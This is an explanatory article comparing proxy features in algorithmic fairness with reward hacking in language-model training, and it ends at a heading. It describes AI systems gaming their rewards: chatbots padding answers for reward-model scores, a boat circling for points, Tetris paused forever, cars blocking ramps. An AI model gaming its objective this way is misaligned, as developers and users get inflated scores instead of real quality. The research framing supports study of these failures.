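# Proxy features in algorithmic fairness and in reward hacking

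## What a proxy feature is in each field

A proxy feature is a property of an input or output that a machine-learning model relies on because the property correlates with something else. A lender's model may rely on an applicant's postcode, which tracks race. A model that grades a chatbot's answers may rely on their length, which loosely tracks their quality. Both models can look accurate on past data and still be objectionable.

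Researchers in algorithmic fairness study automated decisions about people, such as who gets a loan or a job interview, and ask whether those decisions depend on a protected attribute, a characteristic such as race or sex that should not affect them. Researchers on reward hacking study systems that score well on the measure their developers gave them but do poorly on the goal it was meant to represent.

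In algorithmic fairness, a proxy feature stands in for something the model should not use at all, as postcode does for race in a lender's model, while in reward hacking it stands in for something the model is supposed to measure, as length does for quality in a grading model. A proxy feature can therefore be unfair even when it is an excellent predictor, whereas length is a problem because it predicts quality badly once a system starts producing longer outputs because they score higher.

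### Redlining and the deleted attribute

The standard example in fairness research is redlining in American lending. *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) quotes a definition of redlining as "the practice of arbitrarily denying or limiting financial services to specific neighborhoods", generally because the residents are people of colour or poor. A bank can redline without any record of anyone's race, because it only needs addresses. Refusing business in a neighbourhood disproportionately hurts a protected group whenever the group's share of the residents is larger than its share of the whole population, even if the group is not a majority there.

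Computer scientists call deleting a protected attribute from a model's data "fairness through blindness" or "fairness through unawareness". The deletion is meant to stop decisions from depending on the attribute, but they still can if the other features contain the same information, which is called redundant encoding. Suppose A is the attribute, X is everything else in the data, and some function g recovers A from X. Then for any rule f(X, A), the rule f(X, g(X)) makes the same decisions without taking A as an input. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016) rejects unawareness as ineffective for this reason.

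Many weak clues can together reveal the attribute even if no single feature does. If each of many independent clues indicates the right group 60% of the time, a majority vote over eleven of them is right about 75% of the time, and a vote over 101 is right about 98% of the time. Real clues overlap, so the gain in practice is smaller, but a long record of somebody's online activity contains many of them. Dwork and colleagues wrote that removing the fields for a user's sex and for whom the user is interested in from a Facebook profile "almost surely does not hide homosexuality", because an earlier study had predicted men's orientation from that of their male friends. They added that such indirect encodings of an attribute can have a discriminatory effect even when nobody has recognised them.

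How much the remaining features reveal varies and has to be measured. *How Redundant are Redundant Encodings?* reports that more electronic health information added little to what could already be inferred about patients' race and ethnicity, and that the inference stayed noisy. So g is sometimes inaccurate, and deletion then removes more information than the theoretical argument suggests.

Redlining was a human policy, but a trained model can produce the same pattern without anyone intending it, and the legal scholarship is mostly about that case. Barocas and Selbst (2016), in *Big Data's Disparate Impact*, describe the resulting discrimination as almost always an unintended product of the algorithm's use, which makes its source hard to identify or to explain to a court. *Written Testimony of Solon Barocas* (Barocas and Selbst, 2015), submitted to the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission,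 describes Evolv, a company that predicted which employees would soon leave their jobs. One of the best predictors was the distance between home and workplace. Because American cities are segregated, that distance can also track race, so Evolv stopped using it, though other companies did not.

The commuting example is awkward because the model is accurate. Barocas and Selbst call such models "too good" because their accurate predictions reproduce an unequal distribution that already exists. Under US employment law, an employer can defend a practice with unequal effects as a business necessity if it predicts how people will do in the job, and data mining looks for features that are predictive. Barocas and Selbst could find no obvious point at which a relevant feature becomes too closely correlated with group membership to use, nor any obvious degree of relevance that would justify using it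 despite the correlation.

### A reward model that prefers long answers

Reward hacking also begins with a quantity that nobody can observe directly. Developers of chatbots have no formula for a good answer, so they estimate one from comparisons. They show a rater two answers to the same prompt, record which one the rater prefers, and repeat this many thousands of times. They then train a reward model, a network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single score R. The usual assumption, known as the Bradley-Terry model, ties the scores to the choices:

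P(rater prefers answer 1 to answer 2) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

Under this formula, the rater has an even chance of choosing either answer if their scores are equal, and about a 73% chance of choosing the higher-scoring answer if it leads by one point. Training adjusts the network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible under the formula.

Length can enter at this step. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) examined three sets of preference data and found that the longer answer was preferred in 55.7% of pairs in WebGPT, a set of human judgements on long-form question answering, 59.6% in a set that used upvotes on technical questions, and 63.1% in a set of synthetic dialogues. These skews are not large, but a reward model can turn them into a bonus for every longer answer. If a model's only input were which answer was longer, it would fit the WebGPT pairs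 best by scoring the longer answer ln(0.557/0.443), or about 0.23 points, higher in every pair, including those where the shorter answer was preferred.

The actual reward models depended on length far more than the skew would suggest. On WebGPT, scores and lengths had a correlation of 0.72 among answers to the same prompt, yet the model picked the rater's choice only 61.5% of the time, not far above the 55.7% from always choosing the longer answer. Singhal and colleagues traced the cause by tracking the model's confidence on each training pair. It stayed near zero on most pairs, which suggests that the model learned little from most of the data. The longer answer had won in most of the pairs on which the model became confident, and the shorter answer had won in nearly all of those where it was confidently wrong.

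The developers next train the chatbot itself against these scores. In this role the chatbot is called the policy. It produces answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm changes the policy so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The quantity to maximise is

R(prompt, answer) − λ × KL(policy, starting model)

where the KL term measures how far the policy's distribution of answers has moved from that of the model it started as, and λ sets how heavily that movement counts against it. The penalty discourages strange text. It does little to stop a policy from writing more of the same kind of text.

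In the WebGPT setting, the average answer grew from 100 to 230 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). To measure how much of the gain in reward came from length alone, Singhal and colleagues sorted answers into bands of 20 tokens and compared the policy before and after training within each band. Only 2% of the WebGPT gain remained within the bands. The share was 27% for the dialogues and 53% for the technical questions, where the answers had started close to the maximum length and had little room to grow. They then replaced the learned reward with one based only on how close an answer came to a target length. On WebGPT, the resulting answers beat the starting model's in 56% of comparisons, against 58% with the learned reward. The judges were language models, which may favour longer answers. Any such bias would have helped the learned reward more, since its answers averaged 230 tokens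 and those from the length-only reward averaged 118.

A longer answer is often more informative, and a rater may be right to prefer it. But more recent work gives better grounds for calling the extra text padding. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) reports that standard training lengthened the average answer of Qwen3-8B, an open language model, from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens on a chat-quality benchmark. A method that rescaled the reward to discourage padding produced comparable or better gains in quality without the added length, averaging 1,178 tokens.

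This is usually called Goodhart's law, in Marilyn Strathern's popular wording: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes how it happens in language models. Early in training, answers with higher scores really are better. As optimisation continues, the policy moves towards kinds of answer that were rare in the reward model's training data, where the score depends mostly on superficial correlates such as length and no longer tracks quality. The score keeps rising while quality levels off and eventually falls. Wang and colleagues argue that the same gap between score and quality opens when an AI judge replaces the human raters, or when the reward comes from an automatic check such as a software test, because each covers only part of what the developers want.

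Developers have known for several years that length affects reward models' scores, and many now select their preference data to prevent this, but the effect persists. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics problems, each with a wrong answer, a correct answer of about 170 words, and the same correct answer padded to about 480. None of the five chose the correct answer over the wrong one equally often in both versions, as a model unaffected by length would. The oldest favoured the padded answers, as expected, while several of the newer ones scored correct answers lower for being long, sometimes lower than a short wrong answer.

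### Proxy features and proxy targets

Both literatures use "proxy" for two things. So far the word has mostly meant a proxy feature, which is something the model uses. It can also mean a proxy target, a measured quantity that developers train a system to predict or maximise in place of the goal, as when a health system predicts patients' future costs to decide who needs care.

*Are There Exceptions to Goodhart's Law?* (Weerts, Royakkers and Pechenizkiy, 2022) gives a hiring example with both a proxy target and a proxy feature. An employer wants to interview people who would do the job well. Nobody can observe that in advance, so the employer trains a model to predict the appraisal scores of current staff. These scores are the proxy target. If managers have appraised some groups unfairly, a model that predicts the scores perfectly will be unfair too. The proxy feature is one of the model's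 inputs, the number of years an applicant has spent in similar work, which stands in for knowledge of the job. Removing this feature and correcting the appraisals would be separate changes.

| Field | Proxy feature | Proxy target |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic fairness | Commuting distance, which predicts staff turnover and can also track race | Appraisal scores, in place of how well someone does the job |
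| Reward hacking | The length of an answer, in place of its quality | The reward model's score, in place of what people want from an answer |

The two kinds often occur together because a proxy target produces proxy features. *The problem with metrics is a big problem for AI* (Thomas, 2019) describes researchers who looked for predictors of stroke in medical records and found that accidental injuries, benign breast lumps and colonoscopies were among the strongest. None of these makes sense as a risk factor. The records showed who had seen a doctor, had the tests and received the billing code, rather than who had suffered a stroke. People who use a lot of health care have more of everything on file, so signs of heavy health-care use became useful features for predicting this proxy target.

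With long answers, the order is reversed and the proxy feature comes first. The reward model uses length as a proxy feature, and its score then becomes the policy's proxy target. A flaw in the features the reward model uses therefore becomes a flaw in the policy's training objective. Fairness cases usually lack this second stage, because the model's score leads to a decision about a person and no other model trains on it.

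### How the two problems came to be compared

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield appear to have been the first to treat the two problems as one, in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018). They defined misalignment as any case in which a system acts on a reward function that differs from the true welfare of the people concerned. Their opening example was a boat-racing game in which OpenAI had rewarded a system with points, and the system collected them by circling the same targets without finishing the race. They applied the same definition to bias in machine learning, writing that problems of fairness "are fundamentally alignment problems", since an employer who wants to select on ability and not on race or sex has a goal that the algorithm's objective fails to express. This is a very broad claim about objectives. Their definition also covers a robot that resists being switched off, so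 it cannot show that biased hiring and the circling boat share a mechanism.

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) compares the two fields at the level of features. It defines a shortcut as a decision rule that works on the training data but fails to generalise as intended. One example is a Tetris program that paused the game forever to avoid losing. Another is an Amazon recruitment tool that favoured men and could infer an applicant's sex from the name of a women's college. The paper attributes "some—but not all" unfair decisions to shortcuts. Commuting distance, for instance, would still predict turnover in new data, so a search for features that fail to generalise would miss it.

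Weerts and colleagues applied Goodhart's law to methods for making models fair. Many of these methods add a constraint to training, for instance that the model approve loans at the same rate in every group. Such a constraint is a measure that has become a target. A lender can satisfy it by approving people who will be unable to repay, and in the paper's lending example a default harms the borrower. The group the constraint was meant to protect then ends up worse off while the fairness statistic looks perfect, which is essentially reward hacking. Thomas had already discussed biased and gamed metrics together under Goodhart's law in 2019, but did not apply it to fairness constraints.

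These comparisons make it plausible that the failure has the same form in both fields, but they are much weaker evidence that the same methods would detect it. A fairness auditor usually knows which attribute to look for, because the law names it. There is no comparable list for reward models, and Fein and colleagues were still adding to the known biases in 2026. Also, a lender's model scores applicants it did not create, whereas a policy writes the answers that the reward model scores and can write ones unlike any that an auditor has tested.

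## Formal definitions of relying on a proxy, compared

Researchers in both fields have tried to define precisely when a system relies on a proxy. Fairness definitions mostly describe how a feature relates to a protected attribute and to a model's output, while the main definitions of reward hacking compare two reward functions and don't involve features. A smaller set of results, mostly from causal inference, connects the two kinds of definition.

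### Capacity, use and impact

Tschantz (2022), in *What is Proxy Discrimination?*, took apart the definitions in the fairness literature and found that they combine a few recurring elements. Let P be the suspected proxy feature, T the property it may stand in for, Y the outcome a model has to predict, and Ŷ the prediction. For a lender, P might be postcode, T race, Y default on a loan, and Ŷ a credit score. The main elements are:

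- Capacity: P carries enough information to recover T, at least roughly.
- Use: P influences Ŷ.
- Impact: Ŷ ends up associated with T.
- Capacity-induced use: the model uses P because P has capacity for T.
- Substitution: the model uses P because it does not use T.

These are mostly matters of degree, and Tschantz found no combination that was clearly necessary and sufficient. Capacity alone is a very low bar. A genetic test for the sickle-cell allele correlates with race, but it would be odd to say that a doctor who uses it to predict sickle-cell anaemia is using race. Capacity also depends on the population. A feature might have no correlation with race worldwide, a strong one in the United States, none in Georgia and a strong one in Atlanta. It is unclear which correlation matters for a hiring tool sold everywhere but most popular in Atlanta.

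A more demanding test requires both capacity and use. Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues (2024) base a reading of EU law on this test in *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination*. Under that law, a decision based on a criterion "inextricably linked" to a protected characteristic is direct discrimination, which a company generally cannot justify by its business needs. The EU's Court of Justice has treated pregnancy as linked to sex in this way. The test requires use as well as capacity because a model can have access to information without using it. For instance, photographs of faces reveal skin colour, but a system trained on them does not necessarily use skin colour to anyone's disadvantage.

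Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017), in *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, define both elements causally. For them a proxy is any variable that the protected attribute A influences and that the analyst chooses to label as a proxy. A predictor shows no proxy discrimination if

Pr(Ŷ | do(P = p)) = Pr(Ŷ | do(P = p′)) for all p and p′

Here do(P = p) means that someone sets P to p regardless of what would normally have caused it, and everything that depends on P changes accordingly. Weerts and colleagues give the example of a company that ranks applicants for a programming job by their university subject P and their years of programming experience X. Suppose that gender A influences both, in the linear form that Kilbertus and colleagues use:

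P = a·A + noise

X = b·A + c·P + noise

Ŷ = u·P + v·X

Setting P to p and substituting for X gives Ŷ = (u + v·c)·p, plus terms that do not contain p. The predictor is therefore free of proxy discrimination only if u = −v·c. Deleting the subject from the model makes u zero but leaves v·c·p, because computer science students have been programming for longer. The model needs the subject as an input to cancel this effect. The term v·b·A, which comes from gender's other influence on experience, also remains, but the definition permits it.

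Tschantz doubts that a proxy has to be an effect of what it stands in for. An employer who wants to avoid high healthcare costs could ask whether applicants are willing to gather shopping carts, as Walmart did. Good health explains both the willingness and the low costs, and neither causes the other.

Law professors Prince and Schwarcz (2020) look instead at why a feature is useful. They define proxy discrimination as a neutral-looking practice that disproportionately harms a protected group and is useful to the firm at least partly because of its link to the protected attribute, which makes it capacity-induced use. For example, an insurer might find that members of a patient support group have high medical costs because they carry the gene for Huntington's disease. Membership should add no predictive power once the model includes the gene. By contrast, a hiring model that scores vocabulary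 will disadvantage religious applicants if education widens people's vocabulary and also makes them less religious. But vocabulary predicts qualifications through education, and would still predict them in a model that included religion, so Prince and Schwarcz would call this ordinary disparate impact.

The definitions give different results for commuting distance, the predictor of staff turnover that Evolv dropped. Distance has capacity for race, and any model that puts weight on it uses it. But if long commutes themselves make people quit, distance predicts turnover for a reason unrelated to race, so it falls outside Prince and Schwarcz's definition, even though an employee who lost out would be no better off.

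### The same elements in a reward model

The reward model that prefers long answers fits some of these elements well and others badly. Most naturally, P is length, T is quality, Y is the rater's choice and Ŷ is the score.

| Element | Postcode in lending (T is race) | Length in a reward model (T is quality) |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity | Strong where neighbourhoods are segregated | Probably weak: raters preferred the longer answer in 55.7% of WebGPT pairs |
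| Use | Present if changing the postcode changes the score | Present: padding changed how often all five models that Fein and colleagues tested chose the correct answer |
| Impact | The harm: scores differ by race | The purpose: scores should track quality |
| Capacity-induced use | Present if postcode predicts default because of its link to race | Present so far as raters chose long answers for their quality, absent so far as they liked length itself |
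| Substitution | Testable by giving the model race and retraining it | Untestable in this way, because nobody has quality as an input |

The main mismatch is in the row on impact, because a fairness auditor hopes not to find an association between the output and T, while the developer of a reward model is trying to produce one. The last row shows a practical obstacle. An auditor with data on race can train one model with it and one without, then check whether the weight on postcode falls when race is included. Tschantz points out that even this test can mislead, because some algorithms split the weight between two equally useful features whichever of them is the proxy. For quality, developers have only the raters' choices, which the model already predicts.

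Fairness research has a closer match for length. Tschantz cites the legal scholar Hellman, who applies the term "proxy discrimination" to a law firm that recruits from the top 10% of a class to find people who will be effective lawyers. Sloan and Warner (2019), in *The Proxy Problem*, likewise say that developers use proxies when they cannot observe a relevant attribute or cannot afford to. Length resembles class rank in that both stand in for something the decision-maker is entitled to care about.

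Tschantz's scheme leaves out proxy targets. A parole board wants to know who will reoffend, but its records show only who was convicted again, so they miss offenders who weren't caught and include some people who didn't reoffend. Tschantz accepts that using reconviction in place of reoffending could be called proxying and raises concerns about fairness, but sets it aside as a different kind and assumes that everyone agrees to predict reconviction. Definitions of reward hacking, by contrast, start from the gap between the measured quantity and the goal.

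### When a reward is hackable

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. Let J₁(π) be the reward that a policy π earns on average under the true reward function, and J₂(π) what it earns under the proxy. The two functions are hackable if there are policies π and π′ with

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

Switching from π′ to π would then increase the proxy reward but decrease the true reward. If no such pair of policies exists, the proxy is unhackable.

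Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Cleaning each room is worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that gives 1 for the attic, 1 for the bedroom and 0 for the kitchen is unhackable, provided that the robot either cleans a room or leaves it uncleaned. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores 1 on this proxy and is worth 1 to the owner, while cleaning the other two rooms scores 0 and is worth 2.

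The safe proxy stops being safe once the robot can act at random. If the robot cleans only the kitchen, every time, it earns 0 under the two-room proxy and its work is worth 1. If it cleans only the attic, and only half the time, it earns 0.5 on average and its work is worth 0.5, so the proxy ranks the worse policy higher. Skalse and colleagues proved that this happens in general. Over the set of all randomised policies, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two functions gives every policy the same value. This is because expected reward is linear in how often a policy takes each action in each situation. Randomising allows small shifts between any of these frequencies, and two linear functions can rank the results of all such shifts the same way only if they rank every policy the same way. The result still holds when only policies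 that are nearly optimal under the proxy, or nearly deterministic, are considered. For a finite list of policies, however, unhackable proxies that differ from the true reward always exist, as with the robot that cannot randomise.

A chatbot that samples its words is a randomised policy, and Skalse and colleagues conclude that learned rewards are almost certainly hackable. The conclusion is limited, because one misranked pair of policies is enough to make a reward hackable, even if training would never reach that pair. The definition is also symmetric, so it counts policies that do enormous good but score badly on the proxy. In their example, an agent learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change in the process. Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict" and write that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking".

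Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, tie the definition to a base policy, which represents ordinary behaviour before optimisation. For a chatbot, this is the starting model. A reward R̃ qualifies as a proxy for the true reward R only if the two have a positive correlation r over the situations and actions that the base policy produces. Reward hacking occurs when a policy π optimised for R̃ does worse in truth than the base policy:

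J(π, R) < J(π_base, R)

This definition excludes a reward such as R̃ = −R, which nobody would choose as a proxy. It also excludes training that produces mediocre results, as long as they are no worse than at the start. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) adopts this definition and describes it as less strict than Skalse and colleagues' definition.

One of Laidlaw and colleagues' examples is a traffic simulator in which a few autonomous cars can influence the flow of human drivers. The goal is short journeys and the proxy is average speed, and the two are correlated in ordinary driving. Cars trained to maximise average speed learned to block the on-ramps, so that traffic on the highway moved freely while the cars behind them waited indefinitely. Human drivers hardly ever stop on a ramp for good, so the correlation in ordinary traffic did not reveal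 this problem. The researchers also tested chatbot training, using a large reward model as the true reward and a smaller one as the proxy. The starting model scored 16.37 on the true reward. Training on the proxy without a penalty reduced this to 9.16, while training with the usual KL penalty raised it to 16.81.

They also proved a lower bound on how much a policy improves:

(J(π, R) − J(π_base, R)) / σ_R ≥ (1/r) × [(J(π, R̃) − J(π_base, R̃)) / σ_R̃ − √((1 − r²) × χ²)]

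The σ terms are the standard deviations of the two rewards under the base policy, and χ² measures how far the policy's behaviour has moved from the base policy's. The bound guarantees a real gain only if the proxy's gain exceeds a deduction for that distance. There is no deduction if r is 1, but if r is 0.6 and χ² is 1, the proxy has to rise by more than 0.8 standard deviations before the bound guarantees any improvement.

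Rewarding length can meet one definition but not the other. When Singhal and colleagues rewarded length alone, their judges still preferred the new WebGPT answers to the starting model's more than half the time. If the judges were right, this was not reward hacking in Laidlaw and colleagues' sense, because the answers had not become worse. The length reward was still hackable in Skalse and colleagues' sense, since a longer wrong answer can outscore a shorter right one. Neither definition determines whether a model relies on a proxy feature, because a reward model can rely on length without harm, and a policy can hack a reward in a way that nobody can trace to a named feature.

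Laidlaw and colleagues cite studies of bias in policing and health-care algorithms as examples of real-world harm from reward hacking. Under their definition, these cases would count as reward hacking only if the algorithms did worse than the decisions they replaced, and evidence of bias alone does not show that.

### Incentives to respond and incentives to control

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) provides a framework that covers both kinds of system. The analyst draws a causal diagram, marks the system's decision and its objective, and works out what every optimal policy must do. An attribute has a response incentive if every optimal policy responds to it, meaning that a change in the attribute would change the decision in at least some circumstances. A policy is counterfactually fair if each person would have had the same chance of each decision with a different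 protected attribute. By the paper's Theorem 14, all optimal policies are counterfactually unfair with respect to an attribute if and only if that attribute has a response incentive.

Their example is a university that predicts applicants' grades from gender and high school. Race influences which school a student attends, and the school influences the student's education and therefore the grade. Gender has no effect on grades. A badly built predictor could still treat applicants differently by gender, since gender is an input, but this would not improve its predictions. Using the school does improve them, so every optimal predictor responds to race, although race is not an input. Withholding the school from the predictor removes the incentive to respond to race but makes the predictions less accurate.

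The same reasoning applies to reward models. If raters favour the longer of two equally good answers, every reward model that predicts their choices as well as possible must depend on length. More data from the same raters would not remove this dependence, because the preference is in the labels.

Everitt and colleagues have a separate concept for the policy's situation, the instrumental control incentive. A system has this incentive on a variable if influencing the variable is a means of achieving its objective. A diagram allows for such an incentive exactly when a path runs from the decision through the variable to the objective. In their example, a system recommends posts and earns reward for clicks. Its posts affect users' opinions, which affect what users click on, so the system may do better by showing posts that stir up strong emotions. Answer length is on such a path for a chatbot,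 because the chatbot determines the length and the length affects the score. In the grade example, the prediction affects only its own accuracy, so the predictor has nothing to manipulate. The diagrams show only that an incentive can exist, not how strong it is.

### Demographic parity, equalised odds and robustness

These diagrams describe optimal systems in a world whose causes are known, while an auditor has data and an imperfect model. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, worked out what an auditor could expect to see. A predictor f is counterfactually invariant to an attribute A if

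f(X(a)) = f(X(a′)) for all values a and a′

where X(a) is the input as it would have been if A had been a. When A is a protected attribute, this is a form of counterfactual fairness. Nobody can check it directly, because each person has only one actual value of A. The counterfactual can also be hard to specify. Anthis and Veitch (2023), in *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness*, ask what it would mean for a Black defendant to have been white, and whether he would still have grown up in the same neighbourhood with the same schooling.

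An invariant predictor does, however, produce statistical patterns that an auditor can measure. They correspond to two standard fairness criteria:

- Demographic parity: f(X) is independent of A. Predictions have the same distribution in every group.
- Equalised odds: f(X) is independent of A given Y. Predictions have the same distribution in every group among people with the same true outcome.

A lender satisfies demographic parity if it approves 60% of applicants in each group. A second lender satisfies equalised odds if, in each group, it approves 90% of applicants who would repay and 20% of those who would not. If a larger share of one group would repay, the second lender will approve a larger share of that group.

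The fairness criterion that an invariant predictor meets depends on the direction of cause and effect. If the label causes the input, the predictor meets equalised odds. For example, a film critic's rating shapes the text of the review, so a model that infers ratings from reviews should satisfy equalised odds across genres if its predictions are invariant to genre. If the input causes the label, as when the text of a product review earns it votes for helpfulness, an invariant predictor meets demographic parity, unless data selection has linked the attribute to the label. If selection is the only source of that link, the criterion is again equalised odds. Enforcing the wrong criterion can fail to produce invariance or discard useful information. An invariant model must meet the right criterion, but meeting it does not generally prove invariance. Anthis and Veitch identify settings in which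 it does, under further assumptions. In one, race affects whether the police report a crime but not whether anyone commits it, and a predictor is counterfactually fair exactly when it satisfies demographic parity.

A reward model belongs on the side where the input causes the label, because raters choose after reading the answers. Length is now A, the thing that must not matter, though in the earlier table it had the role of postcode. Full invariance to length is probably more than developers want. Veitch and colleagues note that an enthusiastic customer might write a longer, more detailed and therefore more helpful review. A model invariant to enthusiasm would have to ignore the added detail, and a reward model invariant to length would likewise have to ignore any information that the extra length made room for. Work on causal reward models nevertheless uses this condition to reduce length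 bias.

Makar and D'Amour (2022), in *Fairness and Robustness in Anti-Causal Prediction*, connect equalised odds, which they call separation, to shortcuts. They trained models to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays, where both the disease and the patient's sex affect the image. In their training data, 90% of the pneumonia patients were women and 90% of the healthy patients were men. A standard network learned to use sex as a shortcut. It was the most accurate model on data with the same mix, but its performance fell quickly as the mix changed.

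A short calculation shows why equalised odds prevents this. Let E(s, y) be the model's average error for patients of sex s with diagnosis y. The overall error is

Σ_y Pr(y) × [Pr(woman | y) × E(woman, y) + Pr(man | y) × E(man, y)]

Under equalised odds, E(woman, y) equals E(man, y) for each diagnosis, so the proportions of women and men do not affect the total. Makar and D'Amour call this property risk invariance. They proved that the most accurate risk-invariant predictor satisfies equalised odds. In their experiment, training for risk invariance came closer to equalised odds than penalising violations directly did. The most accurate risk-invariant predictor cannot satisfy demographic parity when pneumonia is more common in one sex, because a good detector will then flag more patients of that sex.

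These results depend on sex and pneumonia being correlated without either causing the other. This condition does not hold for the university's grade predictor, because race affected grades through schooling. In that case, the fair predictor is less accurate and will remain so on new applicants.

### Structural differences between the fields

That contrast arises because fairness researchers object to a feature that tracks something that must not matter, while reward hacking researchers object to one that stops tracking something that should matter. Evidence that a feature keeps predicting well would answer the objection in reward hacking. If longer answers kept being better however hard developers trained on length, few people would object to rewarding length. The same evidence would not answer the objection to using high school in the university's model, because high school predicts grades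 reliably but also carries the influence of race. Both objections apply to the X-ray shortcut, and the theorems that connect fairness to robustness apply to cases like it.

The fields also differ in what an auditor knows beforehand. Veitch and colleagues' criteria require data on the attribute or a substitute for it, and Makar and D'Amour's method requires the sex of each patient in the training data. The definitions of reward hacking name no attribute, so they are general but give an auditor no feature to test. The law's list is of limited help to a fairness auditor because it names race but not the many combinations of features that reveal it. Weerts and colleagues point out that developers may not know such a link exists, especially if it arises only when several features combine. Datta and colleagues' detection algorithm searches inside a model for such combinations, but it needs the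 protected attribute to compare them with. An auditor of a reward model would need to compare them with quality, which developers could not measure in the first place.

The settings also differ in that a policy generates the cases that a reward model scores, whereas a lender's applicants exist independently of its model. This weakens both guarantees described above. Makar and D'Amour assume that the training data contain every combination of sex and diagnosis that will occur later, and that X-rays for each combination will keep looking the same. Laidlaw and colleagues' bound applies only to policies that do nothing the base policy would never do, and it guarantees very little once a policy often does things that the base policy rarely did. A hospital with a new mix of patients could meet such conditions, but heavy optimisation of a policy is likely to make them harder to meet.

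One could reply that people adapt to classifiers too. Besides the boat that circles for points, Skalse and colleagues mention universities that rejected their most qualified applicants to look selective and improve their ratings. People do adapt, and nothing in Laidlaw and colleagues' definition requires the policy to be a machine. One could treat applicants' behaviour before they learned a lender's criteria as the base policy. But people usually adapt more slowly and with more difficulty. Moving house for a better postcode is expensive, and an applicant may learn only whether the lender approved the loan. A policy in training receives a score for each answer, and an algorithm adjusts it in response. The difference is therefore one of degree, and it is smallest for classifiers that people have strong reasons and easy ways to game. Much of the fairness complaint is also unaffected by adaptation,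 because applicants cannot change their race to get a loan.

### The case for using proxies

None of these definitions shows that proxies are bad in themselves. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth argues that proxies let people make decisions when the true values are too complicated to measure, and that optimising a proxy does harm only under further conditions. Neth's example has two goods, x and y, which might be happiness and beauty. Their total value is x + y, and limited resources require that 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. If only x is measurable, maximising it drives y to zero and gives a total of about 4.25, whatever the starting point. This is worse for someone who started with 3 of each good, a total of 6, but slightly better for someone who started with 2 of each, a total of 4.

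Neth proposes a condition called Actual Balance to separate such cases. It holds if some good that the proxy omits is above its minimum at the start, and if every achievable state in which that good falls to its minimum is worse than the start. Maximising the proxy then eventually does harm, though it may help for a while. Something similar may explain the mixed evidence on length. WebGPT's answers were short at first, so longer ones may have added useful content, while Qwen3-8B's answers were already long and more length would have improved them little.

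In the fairness literature, Tschantz warns against hunting for proxies for their own sake. Most useful features correlate at least weakly with race or sex, and some learning algorithms will use any feature that helps a little, so an auditor who looks for proxies will find them almost everywhere. A lender that dropped every feature correlated with race would have little left to judge who can repay. Removing one proxy may also shift a model's reliance to another, which researchers on reward models call reward bias substitution. Tschantz recommends prioritizing features that have the most capacity or that show several of the elements together.

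## Evidence from deployed systems

Most of the definitions above concern a system's inputs and what causes them, which outsiders can seldom see. An outcome audit requires less information because it compares decisions the system has already made with a separate record of the goal. Such audits have found serious failures in both fields, but auditors must first find or create that record.

### A health algorithm that predicted costs

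American hospitals and insurers run care-management programmes that give patients with complex illnesses extra nursing and appointments. Places are expensive, so many use software to choose the patients. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) audited one of the most widely used products. By industry estimates, tools of this class score about 200 million people a year. The audit used the scores, inputs and medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. The hospital automatically put forward patients who scored above the 97th percentile and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th.

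The algorithm used the previous year's insurance claims, including age, sex, diagnoses, medicines and detailed costs, but not race, to predict what each patient would cost in the coming year. The hospital used this prediction as a measure of how much care a patient needed, so cost was a proxy target for need.

Obermeyer and colleagues compared the scores with the number of active chronic illnesses in each patient's records. At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had 4.8 such illnesses on average, about a quarter more than the 3.8 for White patients. Laboratory results and vital signs also showed that, at equal scores, Black patients had higher blood pressure, more severe diabetes, worse kidney function and more anaemia. These measurements are a useful check on the illness counts because a diagnosis enters the records only if the patient sees a doctor. Black patients in the sample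 made fewer outpatient visits than White patients despite having more illnesses, so the counts may well understate the gap.

The algorithm looked fair when judged by its target, cost. Black and White patients with the same score went on to cost roughly the same. At the median score, Black patients cost $5,147 a year and White patients $4,995. But Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, so an algorithm that predicted costs accurately would underrate Black patients' needs. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons for the difference in cost, including difficulty in getting to appointments, lower trust in the health system and doctors' biases.

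A comparison of selection rates alone would have suggested that the algorithm favoured Black patients, who made up 11.9% of the sample but 17.7% of those above the automatic threshold. Their disadvantage appears only when the auditor takes illness into account.

To see how much the target mattered, the researchers trained new models on the hospital's data that differed only in what they predicted. When the target was total cost, 14.1% of the patients in the top 3% of predictions were Black. The share rose to 21.0% when the target was avoidable cost (from emergency visits and hospital stays) and to 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic illnesses.

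The paper's abstract reports a much larger change, from 17.7% to 46.5%, but this comes from a simulation, not from a new target. The simulation started with the patients the original algorithm selected and replaced healthier White patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients just below it, until the two groups were equally ill at the threshold. It used each patient's actual illnesses, which a model predicting the coming year would not have, so the 26.7% is a better guide to what a hospital could achieve by changing the target.

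Doctors had the final say over most places and could have corrected the scores, but they corrected them only slightly. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have made the share 18.3%, and choosing those with the most predicted illnesses would have made it 26.9%.

### Why the cost target resembles a misspecified reward

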